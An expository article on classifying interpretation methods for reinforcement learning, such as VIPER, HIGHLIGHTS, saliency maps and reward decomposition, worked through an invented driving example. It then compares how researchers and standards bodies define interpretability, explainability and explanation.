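# Classifying interpretation methods for reinforcement learning, and what interpretation, explanation and justification mean

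## Learned policies and four methods for understanding them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have used it to play Atari games and Go, control robots and drive simulated cars. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. In many current systems, the policy is a neural network that a person cannot read. An interpretation method is any method that aims to make a policy understandable to people. An explanation is one output of such a method, such as a heatmap, a decision tree or a sentence.

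*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus on how to classify methods for interpreting reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Interpretation Methods* (Alharin, Doan and Sartipi, 2020) had already attributed part of the difficulty to ambiguous words such as "interpretation", "explanation" and "justification". Four well-known methods illustrate both problems, but explaining them requires a little background.

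### States, actions, rewards and policies

At each step the agent is in a state, which is the information available to it at that moment, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars or the pixels of a game screen. The agent takes an action, and the environment then returns a reward, a single number, and moves the agent to a new state. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the probability of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and action.

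The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy, written π, can assign each state either a single action or a probability for every action.

Two quantities measure how well things are likely to go. The value V(s) is the total discounted reward expected from state s onwards if the agent follows its policy. The action value, or Q-value, is the same total when the agent first takes a particular action a and follows the policy only after that:

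Q(s,a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its V(s) is the largest Q-value in state s. Many agents learn Q-values from experience. In Q-learning, the textbook method, the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s,a) slightly towards r + γ maxₐ Q(s′,a), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

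In a small problem, the agent learns a table of values with a row for each state and a column for each action. Anyone can look up which action the agent will take and how much higher that action's value is than the others'. A table doesn't work for large or continuous state spaces. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that most methods then approximate the values or the policy with a neural network, and that people need a further step to understand the agent.

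Being able to inspect every weight in a network helps very little in understanding its policy, even when the network is small. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to drive on a simulated highway. The network takes in 25 numbers, passes them through two layers of 256 units and outputs 15 Q-values. It is tiny by current standards but still has about 76,000 adjustable weights, and no single weight stands for "there is a van ahead".

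### A driving example

One invented example is an agent that drives a car. In one state, a slow van is ahead, the lane to the left is nearly clear, and a concrete barrier runs along the right. The agent can steer left, go straight or steer right. Its reward has two parts, one for progress towards its goal and one, always zero or negative, for collisions. All the numbers are made up.

| Action | Goal part | Collision part | Q-value |
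|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Straight | 10 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| Right | 2 | −12 | −10 |

Left is the greedy choice, by half a point. A passenger sees the car move left but cannot tell whether it did so to arrive sooner or to avoid a crash, or how close the decision was. In a real system, the network would output at most the last column, and the passenger would not see it.

### VIPER and HIGHLIGHTS

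One response is to replace the unreadable rule with a readable one. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, usually on one feature of the state at a time ("is the van less than 20 metres away?"), and each path through the tests ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed an algorithm called VIPER that trains such a tree to imitate a network. They wanted controllers that a computer could prove safe, which is far easier with a tree than with a network. The algorithm runs as follows:

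1. Let the trained network control the agent for a number of runs, and record every state along with the network's action there.
2. Draw a training set from the records, picking each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a).
3. Fit a decision tree to that training set with a standard tree-growing algorithm.
4. Let the new tree control the agent, label the states it reaches with the actions the network would have taken, add them to the records, and return to step 2.
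5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

Step 4 addresses a known weakness of imitation. Small errors lead the tree into states the network would never have entered, so the tree must also be trained on the network's labels for those states.

The weight in step 2 comes from a short piece of reasoning about cost. If the tree picks action b where the network would have picked something better, the loss is V(s) − Q(s,b). Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses, averaged over the states the tree visits and multiplied by the number of steps, equal exactly the reward that the tree gives up relative to the network. In the driving state, going straight by mistake costs 0.5 and steering right costs 18. VIPER does not grade the mistakes within a state. It prices all of them at the worst case, so the state's weight is 8 − (−10) = 18, given that the policy is greedy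 and V(s) is therefore 8. On an empty road with Q-values of 8, 7.9 and 7.8 the weight would be 0.2, and a record of the driving state would enter the training set ninety times as often. (Some networks supply only action probabilities. VIPER then uses the logarithms of those probabilities as Q-values.)

The weighting can make the tree much smaller. On the Atari game Pong, with the screen reduced to seven numbers, VIPER found a tree of 769 nodes that scored a perfect 21, while DAGGER, an older imitation algorithm without the weights, needed 7,967. For cart-pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, three nodes were enough. A tree of 31 nodes played a simplified Pong, and the verification software found a flaw in it: when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss. Bastani and colleagues found the region where the tree chose badly and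 added one node by hand at the top, a repair nobody could make to a network by reading it. They then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

Harder tasks need bigger trees, and so far the trees that are both small and as good as their networks have mostly been for simple tasks. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the VIPER paper reports a tree of 9,757 nodes that scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) used a later distillation method and capped its trees at a size of 1,024. Its cart-pole tree scored 488 against the network's 500, but its half-cheetah tree scored 5,023 against 8,898, and its tree for a walking robot scored 1,815 against 3,917. The two papers used different networks, so their half-cheetah results are not directly comparable. Both results are consistent with the conclusion of *Principal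 Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that VIPER does not scale well to control problems with many dimensions or continuous actions.

For the invented car, VIPER would produce a whole decision tree, and the reader could trace this state through it. The van is within 20 metres and the left lane is clear, so the tree would output "steer left". The tree would show this rule but not the reason for it.

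HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, published in the same year, leaves the policy alone and shows people what it does. Watching an agent from start to finish is tedious, because most of what happens is dull (their example is a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour). HIGHLIGHTS therefore looks for states in which the choice of action matters a great deal, and measures the importance of a state as

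I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a).

In the driving state this is 8 − (−10) = 18, the same as the VIPER weight, and the two are equal whenever the policy is greedy. VIPER uses the number to choose which states to train a learning algorithm on, while HIGHLIGHTS uses it to choose which states to show a person.

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in simulation, computes I(s) at every step and keeps a short list of the most important states. A new state replaces the least important one on the list if its I(s) is higher. The summary shows each state with those before and after it, because a single frame of driving means little. For the game Ms. Pac-Man, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 consecutive states, each ending ten states after the important one. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already on the list, so that five near-identical escapes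 from a ghost do not fill the summary. Both versions are still used. *From Actions to Words* (2025), for example, which summarises policies in text, used HIGHLIGHTS summaries as the baseline in its user study.

For the invented car, the reader would get a short video showing the approach to the van, the move to the left and the road beyond, without any reasons or numbers.

Nearly all of the score of 18 comes from the option of steering into a concrete barrier, which no competent policy would take. The gap between the realistic options, left and straight, is 0.5. Amir and Amir acknowledge that when an agent has many possible actions, the worst of them may be irrelevant. They add that a badly trained agent has unreliable Q-values and may therefore miss the states that people would consider important. *I Don't Think So* (2021), which compares agents by their disagreements, computes importance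 for its HIGHLIGHTS baseline as the highest Q-value minus the second highest. By that measure the driving state scores 0.5 and would probably never be shown to the viewer.

### Saliency maps and reward decomposition

A viewer of the clip might next ask what in the scene made the difference. Saliency maps address that question for agents that work from images. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, proposed a version based on perturbation, that is, on altering the input and measuring what happens to the output. They blur a small patch of the frame, run the network again, and record how far its output moves. In symbols, the altered frame is

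I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M,

pixel by pixel, where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades away around it. The score for that point is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

half the squared distance between the two outputs. For π they take the network's raw action scores, before it converts them into probabilities. Repeating this across the frame yields a heatmap. They sample one point in every five along each axis, which for an 80-by-80 frame still means some 256 extra runs of the network. A second map, computed in the same way from the network's value estimate, covers the parts of the image that bear on how well the agent expects to do.

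Blurring a patch removes detail and adds little. Painting a grey square over it would be simpler, but the square would add edges and a colour that the network may react to.

Surprisingly, as the ball approached the agent in Pong, the heatmap highlighted the area around the agent's own paddle but hardly highlighted the ball or anything else. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that exploited a predictable opponent, but later tests have cast doubt on how much people can infer from such maps.

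The score measures how far the network's whole output moves, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the decision changes. Suppose the invented car's network outputs the three Q-values, which replace the raw action scores in the calculation. Blurring the barrier raises the value of steering right from −10 to −2 and changes nothing else, so the score is ½ × 8² = 32. Blurring the van raises the value of going straight from 7.5 to 9.5, so the score is ½ × 2² = 2. The resulting picture would show a bright barrier and a faint van. Yet the car would still steer left with the barrier blurred, whereas blurring the van would make it go straight.

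Alharin and colleagues note that saliency maps in general can highlight features relevant to actions other than the one in question, and they describe a later method, SARFA, that tries to isolate the action of interest. Other variants change what the score measures, so saliency maps of the same frame can differ. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) includes a variant based on the drop in a Q-value. Applied only to the value of steering left, its score would be zero for both the van and the barrier. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same blur as Greydanus and colleagues but measures the change in one layer of the network instead of in its final output.

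None of these methods explains why left is better than straight. Reward decomposition does, at the price of deciding before training how to split the reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, begin with much the same puzzle as the passenger's: in a racing game, did the agent swerve to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle? An ordinary Q-value mixes the two. Their agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward, and the total is the sum:

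Q(s,a) = Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a) + …

The agent still acts on the total. The explanation is a bar chart of the parts, or of the differences between the parts for two actions. For left against straight, the difference is 9 − 10 = −1 for the goal part and −1 − (−2.5) = +1.5 for the collision part. The answer to the passenger is that left is one point worse on progress but 1.5 points better on safety, so its total is 0.5 higher. For left against right, the differences are +7 and +11, so left is better on both parts.

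A chart with ten types of reward is crowded, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a "minimal sufficient explanation". It contains the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, plus the smallest set of disadvantages needed to show that every one of those advantages was necessary. In the example with two types, nothing can be left out, so the explanation for choosing left over straight contains both the collision advantage of 1.5 and the goal disadvantage of 1.

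How the agent learns the parts affects how it behaves. An earlier scheme, HRA, updates each part as if the agent would then always take the action that is best for that part alone. In a small grid world, this led an agent to stand directly below a treasure and walk into the wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, and the gold part of the agent's Q-value still included gold that it never went to collect. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part as if the agent will take the action with the best total, and they prove that the parts then converge to the correct numbers for agents that store their values in a table.

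The highway agents of Septon and colleagues are a real counterpart to the invented car. They had three types of reward, and one agent, "Fast and Furious", earned 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-most lane. HIGHLIGHTS chose the states to show, and bar charts split the Q-values in each state by reward type. However, Septon and colleagues trained these agents with HRA. They checked that it learned about as well as ordinary training on the highway, but good driving does not establish that each bar accurately forecasts the reward it represents.

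### The usual labels

Most of the literature sorts these methods as intrinsic or post-hoc and as local or global. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, gives the common definitions. A policy is intrinsically interpretable, or intrinsic, when its own form is readable, like the three-node tree that balances the cart-pole. A method is post-hoc when it is applied to a policy without changing it, as saliency maps and HIGHLIGHTS are. Explanations are local when they concern one decision, like the heatmap of a single frame or the bars for a single state, and global when they concern the policy's behaviour as a whole, like a set of HIGHLIGHTS clips.

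A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate a policy. VIPER's tree is a surrogate if the network keeps driving and the tree only helps people understand it. If engineers replace the network with the tree, as Bastani and colleagues intended, the tree is an intrinsic policy. Trees are also hard to classify by scope, because a tree describes the whole policy but, as *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) observes, a single path through it accounts for a single action.

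Reward decomposition is hard to classify for another reason. Septon and colleagues class it as intrinsic because it is part of the agent's training, but it makes only the network's outputs more informative, and the network itself remains as hard to interpret as any other.

The usual labels are hard to apply even to these four familiar methods, and there are several hundred to sort. Alharin and colleagues use six "categorization metrics", including the scope of an explanation, its format and the stage of training at which a method applies. In this literature, a "categorization metric" is a criterion for sorting and is seldom a number. Of the six, a researcher could measure only the one that covers fidelity (how closely an explanation matches the policy) and accuracy.

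The other question is what to call the aim of helping a person understand a policy, which all four methods can serve, and what to call the tree, clip, heatmap and bar chart they produce. The terminology is far from settled. Bastani and colleagues wrote of verification, Amir and Amir of summaries, Greydanus and colleagues of visualisation, and Juozapaitis and colleagues of explanations.

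## Why interpretation and explanation mean different things to different authors

Machine learning papers often call a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and concluded that the term was ill-defined and that authors were using it for several distinct ideas. He had also considered another possible reason for the missing definitions, that everyone agreed on one but nobody had written it down.

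Many authors have since offered definitions, but they disagree, and some use the same words in nearly opposite senses. Most of the disagreement is about "interpretability" and "explainability", which refer to a property of a system. An author's definition of that property usually determines what they mean by "interpretation" and "explanation".

### Interpretability as the wider term

Lipton treats explanation as one kind of interpretability. He divides interpretability into transparency, which means understanding how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which means getting useful information from a model without necessarily learning how it works.

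Lipton distinguishes three senses of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training algorithm, for example whether anyone can prove that it will converge to a single solution.

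A policy can be transparent in one sense and opaque in another. Anyone can simulate VIPER's three-node tree for the cart-pole, but its 9,757-node tree for the half-cheetah is too large to hold in mind, even though each test in it may make sense alone and the path to one action may be short. Lipton therefore denies that decision trees, rule lists or linear models are interpretable by nature, and a compact neural network can be more transparent than a deep tree.

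His best reason for including post-hoc explanation is that people rely on it with each other. We consider human decision-makers interpretable because they can tell us why they did something, even though we can't read their decisions directly from their brains and the process that produces the account may differ from the one that produced the decision. Post-hoc explanation also has a practical advantage, because researchers can study an opaque model after training without reducing its performance.

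Lipton also gives an example from reinforcement learning. Krening and colleagues trained one model to choose actions and another to turn the first model's internal representation of the state into verbal advice. The second model learned to reproduce human players' explanations, so its advice could sound plausible without describing how the agent decided. Lipton warns that explanations optimised to satisfy people may mislead them.

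Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation. He accepts Lipton's view that explanation is post-hoc interpretability, but he treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Following Biran and Cotton, he defines both as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision.

Miller doesn't argue separately for merging the two words, but his definition makes the merger reasonable. It concerns how much the observer ends up understanding, however that happens. The observer may be given an explanation, or the designer may build a system whose decisions are easier to understand in the first place. If both lead to the same understanding, one word for it is enough.

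He does keep "explanation" separate. It can mean the mental process of finding and selecting causes, the product of that process (an answer to a why-question), or the social process of passing the knowledge on. By this standard, a HIGHLIGHTS clip of the invented car moving left makes the agent more interpretable only if the viewer learns something about what caused the move.

Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also wanted a single term and consulted the *Oxford Learner's Dictionary* to choose it. Its senses of "interpret" include explaining the meaning of something and translating speech from one language into another. They reasoned from the first sense that interpretation contains explanation, and concluded that explanation is about what to convey, while interpretation is also about how to convey it. They recommended "interpretability" for the ability to produce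 explanations of a model's decisions and present them so that non-experts understand them and can ultimately predict what the model will do.

The dictionary entries that Puiutta and Veith quote don't really support this distinction. One defines "explain" as telling somebody about something in a way that makes it easy to understand, which is already about how to convey it. The same entries would justify "explainability" as the single term, and their own title uses "explainable".

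Their better reason is that the definition includes the lay reader. Extracting the right information from a policy doesn't help a passenger if only an engineer can understand it. They complain that researchers often neglect this side of the problem, and the definition makes it harder to neglect. Researchers can also measure the ability to predict behaviour.

### Interpretability as a property of the policy

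In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) distinguish interpretability from explainability. They define interpretability as a passive quality of a model that people can understand in its existing form. Explainability is active and covers any external procedure, usually post-hoc, that gives insight into a trained model. They use "intelligibility" for both. In the journal version, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2024) describe interpretability as an intrinsic property and explainability as a post-hoc operation.

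Their best reason is safety. Before a driving policy goes on the road, somebody should be able to inspect the rule that will steer the car. If the policy is readable, the inspector can examine the rule itself and correct it, as Bastani and colleagues did when they added one node to their Pong tree. A post-hoc method instead gives the inspector something like a surrogate or a heatmap, which may not represent the policy well. Using one word for both cases would hide that difference.

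Glanois and colleagues write that, at first sight, interpretability gives people an understanding of parts and processes, and explainability an understanding of functions and goals. But they don't claim that this distinction is perfectly sharp. They accept an argument that even post-hoc understanding needs some grasp of the model itself, because a person who thoroughly understands a decision can also work out what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, a passenger who knows only that the car moved left to avoid the van can't tell what it would have done if there had been a cyclist in the left lane.

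Glanois and colleagues also acknowledge that both properties depend on the observer and the context. An engineer may find a policy intelligible when a legislator doesn't, and they mostly take the designer's point of view. Even a "passive quality of a model" therefore depends on who is examining the model. Like Lipton, they note that a person may be able to simulate a network with a few hidden units but not a very deep tree.

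The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a similar distinction for machine learning in general. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) summarises her usage as calling models interpretable when people can understand them as they stand, and using explainability for the ability to explain models with post-hoc techniques. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, applies this view to reinforcement learning. It describes neural-network policies as typically impossible to understand or trust, and suggests using a decision tree or a list of rules for the policy or the value function.

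Under Rudin's definition, a saliency map cannot make a network interpretable, because the network itself is still as hard to understand as before. Krajna and colleagues find her definitions pragmatic but somewhat restrictive. The restriction matters for a complex robot controller, because an engineer may have to choose between a policy that is interpretable in Rudin's sense and one that performs well.

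Krajna and colleagues differ again, defining explainability as a technical understanding of how a model's inputs lead to its outputs, and interpretability as the ability to say literally what happens "behind the curtain". Later in the same paragraph, they also describe interpretability as the ability to explain or present results in terms that people understand. These two senses of interpretability are different abilities, because a good communicator could give the passenger a clear account of a lane change without knowing anything about how the network works inside.

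They also report a scheme by Roscher and colleagues, in which transparency concerns the learning method, interpretability concerns the model together with its data, and explainability adds the human recipient. Puiutta and Veith instead made the human recipient part of interpretability.

### Explanations that are both understandable and complete

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) judge an explanation by its interpretability and its completeness. An interpretable explanation describes the inside of a system simply enough for a person to understand, in words that are meaningful to that person. A complete explanation describes the system's operation accurately, and it is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They consider a model explainable only if it meets both criteria, so a model can be interpretable without being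 explainable.

It is hard for an explanation to be both complete and easy to understand. A printout of every weight and operation in Septon and colleagues' highway-driving network would be a complete explanation, but no driver could use it. "The car avoids obstacles" is easy to understand, but nobody could use it to predict whether the car will pass a particular van or brake behind it. Gilpin and colleagues therefore want systems to offer descriptions at several levels of detail, and they want researchers to judge a method at all of those levels instead of only a convenient one.

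Gilpin and colleagues' strongest reason for including completeness in a definition of explainability is ethical. People tend to prefer simple descriptions, so a designer who relies on their ratings may end up with a system that persuades them instead of informing them. Gilpin and colleagues credit Herman with identifying this danger. They consider it fundamentally unethical to increase trust with a simplified description whose limits the user cannot understand. If the definition includes completeness, such a description can't be called a success.

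Almost nothing fully meets the definition. They say it is hard to achieve both qualities at once, so for a large network explainability can only be a matter of degree, and somebody has to decide how much completeness is enough. They also expect explainable systems to answer relevant questions, defend their actions and be open to audit, which is far more than a heatmap or a tree can do alone.

Puiutta and Veith count the ability to predict what a system will do as part of interpretability. Gilpin and colleagues instead use that ability to measure completeness, which they contrast with interpretability.

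### Official definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines explainability and interpretability in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, which guides organisations on handling the risks of AI. In NIST's definitions, explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability refers to the meaning of the system's output in the context of what its designers built it to do. NIST adds that transparency can show what happened in the system, explainability can show how it made a decision, and interpretability can show why it made the decision and what that means for the user.

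In the driving example, describing how the network turned the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles into three Q-values would serve explainability. Telling the passenger that the car moved left because going straight carried a higher risk of collision would serve interpretability.

NIST uses the terms in nearly the opposite way from Glanois and colleagues and Rudin. They use "interpretability" when people can follow the model's own workings, which NIST puts under explainability. In an April 2021 report, NIST (2021) drew on experimental psychology, including research on how people interpret numbers, to argue that machine learning systems have to meet two distinct requirements. A draft taxonomy of AI risk from October of that year (NIST, 2021) treats explainability as whether people can easily understand a model's operations, and interpretability as whether they can use its output to make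 a meaningful decision. A developer looking for a fault needs to understand the operations, while a driver deciding whether to take back control of the car needs to know what the output means, and a diagram of the network may not help with that.

Even so, the framework recommends reducing risks to interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction. Most people, including Miller, would call that description an explanation. NIST is revising the framework, so its wording may change.

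The international standards bodies ISO and IEC chose "explainability" as the general term. In a technical specification published in September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) define it as a property that enables a given human audience to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. They add in a note that methods for explainability can also enable interpretations, and need not produce explanations. They chose a general term because regulators may ask for explainability, interpretability or transparency, and the specification is meant to help organisations comply whichever word the regulator uses.

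Puiutta and Veith chose "interpretability" as their general term and Glanois and colleagues chose "intelligibility", so there are now three words for much the same broad idea.

In the March 2025 draft of the specification, ISO/IEC (2025) also distinguish explanation from interpretation. They define an explanation as the result of expressing reasons in a way that humans can understand, and an interpretation as the result of a human understanding those reasons. The reasons may include justifications, which need not be what produced the decision. On these definitions, the bar chart of Q-values is an explanation, and what the passenger understands from it is an interpretation. A passenger who worked out the car's rule by watching it overtake a hundred vans would have an interpretation without an explanation.

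The draft defines intrinsic interpretability in much the usual way, and adds that a structure of millions of parameters doesn't usually qualify.

### One sentence under each definition

If the manufacturer of the invented car announced that its driving agent was "interpretable but not explainable," the meaning of the claim would depend on whose definitions the reader had in mind.

| Definitions | What the sentence means |
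|---|---|
| Miller | A contradiction, since the two words are synonyms. |
| Puiutta and Veith | A contradiction, since an interpretable agent comes with explanations that lay people can understand. |
| Lipton | The policy is transparent, but there is no post-hoc explanation of it. |
| Glanois and colleagues; Rudin | People can understand the policy as it stands, but have no post-hoc method for explaining it. |
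| Krajna and colleagues (first definition of interpretability) | Somebody can say what happens inside the agent, but not how its inputs lead to its actions. |
| Gilpin and colleagues | People can understand descriptions of the agent, but the descriptions leave out too much. |
| NIST | Users can tell what the car's actions mean and why it takes them, but nobody can describe the mechanism. |
| ISO/IEC (reading "interpretable" as intrinsically interpretable) | The policy has an intelligible form, but the audience in question cannot comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. |

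The ISO/IEC reading makes sense only if there are two audiences, such as engineers who can read the policy and passengers who can't. It is hard to imagine any case in which the reading based on Krajna and colleagues would be true.

These differences would lead readers to draw different conclusions from the same announcement. Suppose the manufacturer has replaced the network with a small decision tree and provides nothing else. A reader who follows Rudin would take the announcement as good news, because a policy that people can read needs little post-hoc explanation. A reader who follows NIST would take it to mean that nobody can describe how the car decides, which is false, because the tree shows how it decides. A reader who follows Gilpin and colleagues would take it as a warning that information is missing, which is also wrong, because the tree describes the policy completely.

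Lipton proposes that authors say which definition they are using whenever they claim interpretability. They can demonstrate transparency directly, but if they mean post-hoc interpretability, he asks them to state what the explanation is for and provide evidence that it achieves that.

### Why the usage diverges

Puiutta and Veith suggested two causes in 2020. Authors may use different words for the same thing because there are no official definitions, or they may have a real distinction in mind but never write it down. A reader who finds "transparent" in one paper and "interpretable" in another often can't tell whether the two words mean the same thing.

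Official definitions are no longer lacking, as they were in 2020, but they don't agree. A researcher who follows NIST will keep the two words apart, while one who follows ISO/IEC will use "explainability" for the whole subject. Neither definition changes the meaning of papers already in print, which surveys still cite side by side.

Authors also come from different fields and have different goals. ISO/IEC attributes the inconsistent terminology to the number of stakeholders and communities involved. Gilpin and colleagues found research on explanations in fields including machine learning, human-computer interaction, crowdsourcing, machine teaching, AI ethics and technology policy.

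How people define interpretability can depend on why they want it. Lipton argues that people ask for it when a model's test score doesn't capture everything they care about. Some want reasons to trust the model. Others want to discover causes in the data, know whether the model will work in new conditions, give a human decision-maker more information, or check that decisions are fair.

A single method rarely serves all of these goals. A heatmap would have been useless to Bastani and colleagues, who needed a policy a computer could verify. The passenger in the hypothetical car wants to know why it moved left and may not care about the complete rule. Someone contesting an unfair decision needs reasons specific enough to dispute. People with such different needs understandably define the words differently.

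"Interpretation" and "explanation" are also hard to tell apart because their everyday meanings overlap. The dictionary that Puiutta and Veith consulted uses "explain" to define "interpret". Ordinary usage doesn't determine how to separate the two as technical terms, and authors have drawn different, useful distinctions: between a model and a method applied to it, between mechanism and meaning, and between expressing reasons and understanding them.

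Even "why" is ambiguous, because it can mean "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller cites from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Asking why planets are spherical calls for physics, since they aren't round for a purpose, while asking why ball bearings are spherical calls for their designers' purpose. If the passenger asks why the car steered left, "because left had the highest Q-value" answers "how come?" and "to avoid a collision" answers "what for?". Miller and NIST both sort questions into what, how and why, but Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, while NIST assigns why-questions to interpretability and how-questions to explainability.

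Researchers in reinforcement learning know that the meanings of interpretation and explanation are unsettled. *Towards A Research Community In Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper proposing a workshop, lists the difference between explainability and interpretability among its questions.

### What people in the field mean by the words

Published definitions may not reflect how people use the words at work. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on or study explanation methods for language-processing systems. They recruited 14 of them by contacting 94 experts, and found the other through a referral. In the interviews, held between December 2023 and September 2024, they asked each person, among other questions, to define the two words and say how they differ.

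Seven of the 15 said the words were interchangeable. But ten described explainability as explaining a model's output or decision, regardless of what happens inside the model. Ten described interpretability as understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, independently of any particular output.

Only eight people did not call the words interchangeable, so at least two of the ten who gave the majority definition of explainability also called the words interchangeable. The same is true of interpretability. Some people seem to have a distinction in mind but don't expect anyone to observe it. The two groups of ten may not be the same people, and we can be sure only that at least five interviewees gave both majority definitions.

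The study is too small to show how common any of these views is, and Dhaini and colleagues caution against generalising from its percentages. Its participants worked on language, and people who work on reinforcement learning may use the words differently. The participants received the questions beforehand, so some could have looked up the definitions. The researchers grouped the answers into themes by a method that openly relies on their own judgement, so another team might have counted differently.

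Dhaini and colleagues also report that practitioners used simpler and more consistent terminology than academic researchers. This comparison is especially weak because it includes only five or six academics. The paper lists ten participants from industry and five from universities, but elsewhere gives the numbers as nine and six.

The interviews suggest that many people who work with explanation methods know of a distinction between the two words, even if they don't always use it. The majority's version resembles those of Rudin and of Glanois and colleagues, in which interpretability concerns the model itself. NIST's framework, published in the year the interviews began, does nearly the opposite, using "explainability" for the model's mechanisms and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output.

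## Using interpretation for the aim and explanation for the output

Alharin and colleagues write in their conclusion that they tried to use "interpretation" for the objective of the methods and "explanations" for the individual outputs. For the invented car, interpretation would be the aim of helping somebody understand how it drives, and a heatmap of the road with the van and the barrier would be an explanation.

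Alharin and colleagues don't argue for this usage, but the methods they review give a reason for it, because a method can have a good aim and a poor output. Maes and colleagues, for example, wanted policies that people could read. They wrote policies as formulas made of variables, constants and operators such as minimum and square root, and measured interpretability by counting these symbols. Alharin and colleagues object that the paper contains no samples of the resulting explanations and no test with non-experts. With separate words for the aim and the output, a reviewer can approve of the interpretation that Maes and colleagues aimed for and still doubt the explanations.

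One aim can also lead to several kinds of output. "Interestingness" analysis aims to help people understand an agent by collecting statistics about it, such as which observations are rare and where the agent acts unexpectedly, but Alharin and colleagues note that it generates a huge amount of information. Sequeira and Gervasio later presented the same elements in a short video, a different explanation with the same aim.

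One kind of output can serve several aims. According to Alharin and colleagues, Greydanus and colleagues used heatmaps to watch policies develop during training, to find out why some agents played badly and to identify agents that earned high rewards for the wrong reasons.

### How far the survey follows its own rule

Alharin and colleagues usually call a procedure an "interpretation method". When they sort methods by format, they call each method's output the explanation, as their rule requires.

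Elsewhere they are less consistent. Their criterion "explanation type" divides methods into post-hoc, intrinsic and a combination of both, according to what a method does to the original model. The explanation itself may not show this difference, since a heatmap can look much the same whether a separate procedure or an extra layer inside the network produced it. Under their rule, this criterion should be called "type of interpretation method".

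"Scope of interpretation" looks more defensible, since somebody can aim to understand one lane change or the whole policy. But under that heading they describe methods that give "interpretations for a specific decision", which treats interpretations as outputs, and they later call the same criterion "scope of explanations". They also define fidelity as how truthful "the interpretation" is to the model, although only an output, such as a heatmap or a tree, can be truthful.

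These slips are small, and copy editing could fix most of them. VIPER raises a harder problem. Alharin and colleagues acknowledge that its main purpose is verification, so if interpretation is an aim, VIPER is not obviously an interpretation method. They include it because it outputs decision trees, which are inherently interpretable.

Aims belong to the people who design or use a method, and those aims may differ. An engineer can run VIPER to understand a network, even though Bastani and colleagues designed it for another purpose. Whether VIPER counts as an interpretation method therefore depends on who is using it and why.

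### Whether interpretation comes before or after the explanation

Other authors use "interpretation" and "explanation" for different stages. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021), a paper on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), defines an explanation as "the process of describing one or more facts" in a way that helps a person understand something related to them. The facts must be beyond dispute, such as the weights of a network. The paper calls the output of this process the "explanans", a term from the philosophy of science, and defines interpretation as "the assignment of meaning (to an explanation)".

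For the heatmap of the driving scene, the explanation would be the process of blurring patches and recording how much the network's output changes. The heatmap would be the explanans. The interpretation would be the statement that a bright patch is one where blurring changes the output a lot.

Palacio and colleagues want people to agree on such meanings in advance, as they do with the key to a map. It doesn't matter whether red or blue stands for high values if everyone knows which. So a reader's private impression of the heatmap is not its interpretation. They say that matching the reader's existing ideas speeds up understanding but doesn't change the interpretation.

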